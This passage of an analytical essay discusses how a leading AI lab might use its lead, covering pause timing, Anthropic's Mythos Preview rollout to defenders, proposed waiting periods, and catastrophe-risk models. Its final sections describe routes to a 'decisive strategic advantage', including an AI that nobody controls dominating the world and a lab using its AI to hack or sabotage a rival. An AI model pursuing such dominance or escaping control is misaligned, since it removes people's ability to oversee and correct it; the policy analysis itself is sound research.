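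A leader must therefore decide when to use its lead. In Gan's model, an early pause reduces risk more than a later one. By his formulas, if every lab stopped capability research for three months at the start of the takeoff period and did not increase its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 66 per cent. The same pause at the halfway point would reduce it only to about 72 per cent, because waiting with a more capable system is more dangerous and less of the takeoff remains to benefit from the pause.

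That result depends on Gan's assumption that researchers learn the same amount from a month of safety research at every level of capability. If Amodei is right that they learn far more from stronger models, a later pause could be better. Three quarters of the hazard in Gan's baseline falls in the second half of the path. A leader that saved its three-month lead until then could spend six months on that half instead of three and still finish at the same time as its rival.

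### What Anthropic's lead with Claude Mythos Preview bought

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't sell it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations could search their own code for security flaws before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

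Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said one release in April fixed 271 flaws found with the model. Fixes to other software took longer. When Anthropic announced the model, it said more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. A model can find a flaw in hours, but people then have to confirm it, write a fix and persuade users to install the fix.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it succeeded in two of ten attempts in AISI's test. The difference is too small to show that either model was better.

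Anthropic had been holding Mythos back since February, so its lead over OpenAI on this test was at most about two months. It was probably shorter, since OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.5 some time before releasing it. Amodei described a longer lead in October, writing that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic “a significant chunk of a several-month model lead”, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. Both estimates could be right, because AISI tested only hacking and Amodei may have meant the model's general ability.

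OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with its own safeguards, so its release didn't immediately give every attacker an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview. The more important deadline for defenders was the arrival of a comparable open-weight model. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had installed the fixes. This is only one of Mythos Preview's capabilities, but it suggests that defenders had roughly six months before a freely downloadable model seriously threatened anyone who updated slowly.

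Anthropic's restraint was useful mainly because it gave defenders early access. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, OpenAI would have caught up just as soon, and Mozilla would have started its repairs later.

### Proposals for spending a lead

Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Business Standard reports that companies would use the time for alignment, security, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together so that none loses its commercial position, and he doesn't expect one company's lead to provide the extra time. He also wants America to stay ahead of China.

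In November he proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used. If the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day version throughout the takeoff period, the delays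 would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay would set Anthropic back only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can make up most of the lost time. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to each new model and forces researchers to keep working with a weaker one.

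Even 3.5 to 5 months is much less than Amodei's year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 12 weeks. But even a four-week delay is longer than some recent leads between OpenAI and Google, so a company that alone adopted a much longer wait could quickly fall behind.

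Outsiders also can't tell how much of its lead Anthropic is giving up. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The company's October stock market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. That suggests the delay is real, because a false statement in a filing could have legal consequences, but it doesn't show how much of the lead Anthropic loses by waiting.

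AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American regulation to slow development. In its worked example, as Gan describes it, outside assessors estimate the risk at each of three companies and the government caps it. The forecasters judge that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period:

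1. Without a pause, the total hazard H is 1.39. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or 75 per cent.
2. A year of safety research cuts all the later hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, or 0.49.
3. Keeping the existing system in use during the pause adds about 0.02.
4. The new total is 0.51, which gives a probability of 40 per cent.

Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the answer would be 40 per cent. The calculation therefore shows what the forecasters' judgment implies about a year of safety work, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right. It also assumes that computing power stops growing during the pause. When Gan lets computing power grow and has all three labs slow their research instead of pausing, for a delay of at most 12 months, the lowest probability they can reach is 47 per cent.

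No American company leads its nearest domestic rival by 12 months, and America doesn't lead China by that much either. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so he wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

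OpenAI's 2018 charter proposed a different solution, in which the follower gives up the race. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a rival kept such a promise, the leader would no longer need to worry about that rival catching up, and the two could share safety techniques immediately.

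But the charter lets OpenAI judge whether another project has the right values and is close enough. The pledge would also bind only one follower, so a leader would still have to hurry if Google or a Chinese company was just behind. In November 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, even though both companies' leaders had said AI was advancing too fast.

### Leaders don't know how far ahead they are

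To plan how much of its lead to use, a company needs to know how long that lead is. It can see the models its rivals have released but not those they keep private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Anthropic may have overestimated its lead with Mythos for this reason.

Suppose a leader needs three months to make a capability safe and believes its rival is four months behind, but the rival is equally likely to be one month or seven months behind. If the leader takes the three months, it has an even chance of losing first place. If it does lose first place and the adoption lag is one month, the rival would run the capability unprotected for three months. To be sure of staying first, the leader would have to finish its safety work in less than a month.

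Better information about competitors' progress could help, but its effect on safety is uncertain. Business Standard reports that Elon Musk has suggested AI companies give competitors early access to their models to check for security risks before release. This would also show each company roughly where it stands. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, however, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A company that learned its lead was two weeks long might abandon a pause it would otherwise have completed.

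A lead can also disappear suddenly if someone steals the model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic said it delayed its pretraining partly to improve protection against theft. If the thief is a foreign government, the lead falls to zero and A may be very long, because a military laboratory has no customers or American regulators pressing it to adopt safeguards.

### What one company's restraint achieves

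Gan estimates what happens when one of three racing labs holds back and the others respond. He starts from his baseline race, which has a 50 per cent research share and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

| Restrained share for capability research | Rivals' share if one lab holds back | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
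| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that all three could achieve together. Most of its reduction comes from making its own systems less dangerous. The risk would fall to 61 per cent even if the rivals kept their share at 50 per cent, and their decision to slow down lowers it by only another four percentage points.

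Rivals might even speed up in response to a small act of restraint by one lab. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize is relative to what each lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and speed up if it is less than that. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others.

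These figures probably understate what a real leader could achieve. The three labs in Gan's model start level, so the one that holds back has no lead to use. They also don't adopt one another's safety techniques. A leader that used three months to develop a good technique and then gave it away could make its rivals safer without slowing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can also persuade a willing rival to do the same.

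If rivals neither copied the technique nor slowed down, Gan's estimate would be close to the best one company could hope for. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole frontier.

### Using a lead to dominate

A leader could use its lead to make sure that nobody ever catches up, rather than to work on safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the advantage this would require a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological or other superiority large enough for one project to dominate the world. The project could be a company, a government or an AI that nobody controls.

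Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the typical lag between projects. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If the same progress takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. In Gan's 18-month path, a rival three months behind starts long before the leader finishes, but is eventually far less capable than the leader for a short time.

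A large temporary advantage isn't necessarily decisive. The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, but it had few bombs at first and didn't use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. An AI company with a three-month lead would have much less time. It might do great damage through hacking, but it would struggle to build factories or equip an army before its rival caught up. It could gain time by using its AI to sabotage the rival's research.

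*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) considers a slower route to dominance. It asks whether a leading economy's head start could grow until a follower could no longer catch up. Its model has one leader and one follower, and the lead can grow in three ways:

- Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.
- Wide use of AI generates data that improves the technology, which leads to wider use.
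- Income from AI pays for more chips, which bring in more income. This can work even if rivals copy the technology fairly freely.

The study ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions. It counted an advantage as decisive when the leader's income from AI was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs reached that point, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment adjusted. AI that improved AI research contributed in 96 per cent of those runs. Nearly all of the other 82 reached it by reinvesting income in chips.

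These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination of assumptions is. The model also leaves out alliances, other countries and military power. The model's timing results are more informative. In runs where AI improved AI research, the median time to reach a decisive advantage was about ten years, and the shortest was about three. A follower seven months behind would therefore usually have years to respond before its economic position became hopeless.

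In the model, responding early matters more than responding forcefully. One response was to slow the leader's research and restrict its ability to expand. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, this response still prevented a decisive advantage in over 90 per cent of the cases driven by reinvested income, but in only 12 per cent of those where AI was improving AI research.

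Governments already speak as though the result of the race could be permanent. President Trump said in September that “whoever wins AI, wins”, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. A government that expects its rival to use a lead for domination has good reason to interfere while the gap is still small. An American company that wants time for safety work therefore needs to convince Beijing that it will use the time that way, and its promises are unlikely to be enough while its own government talks of winning.
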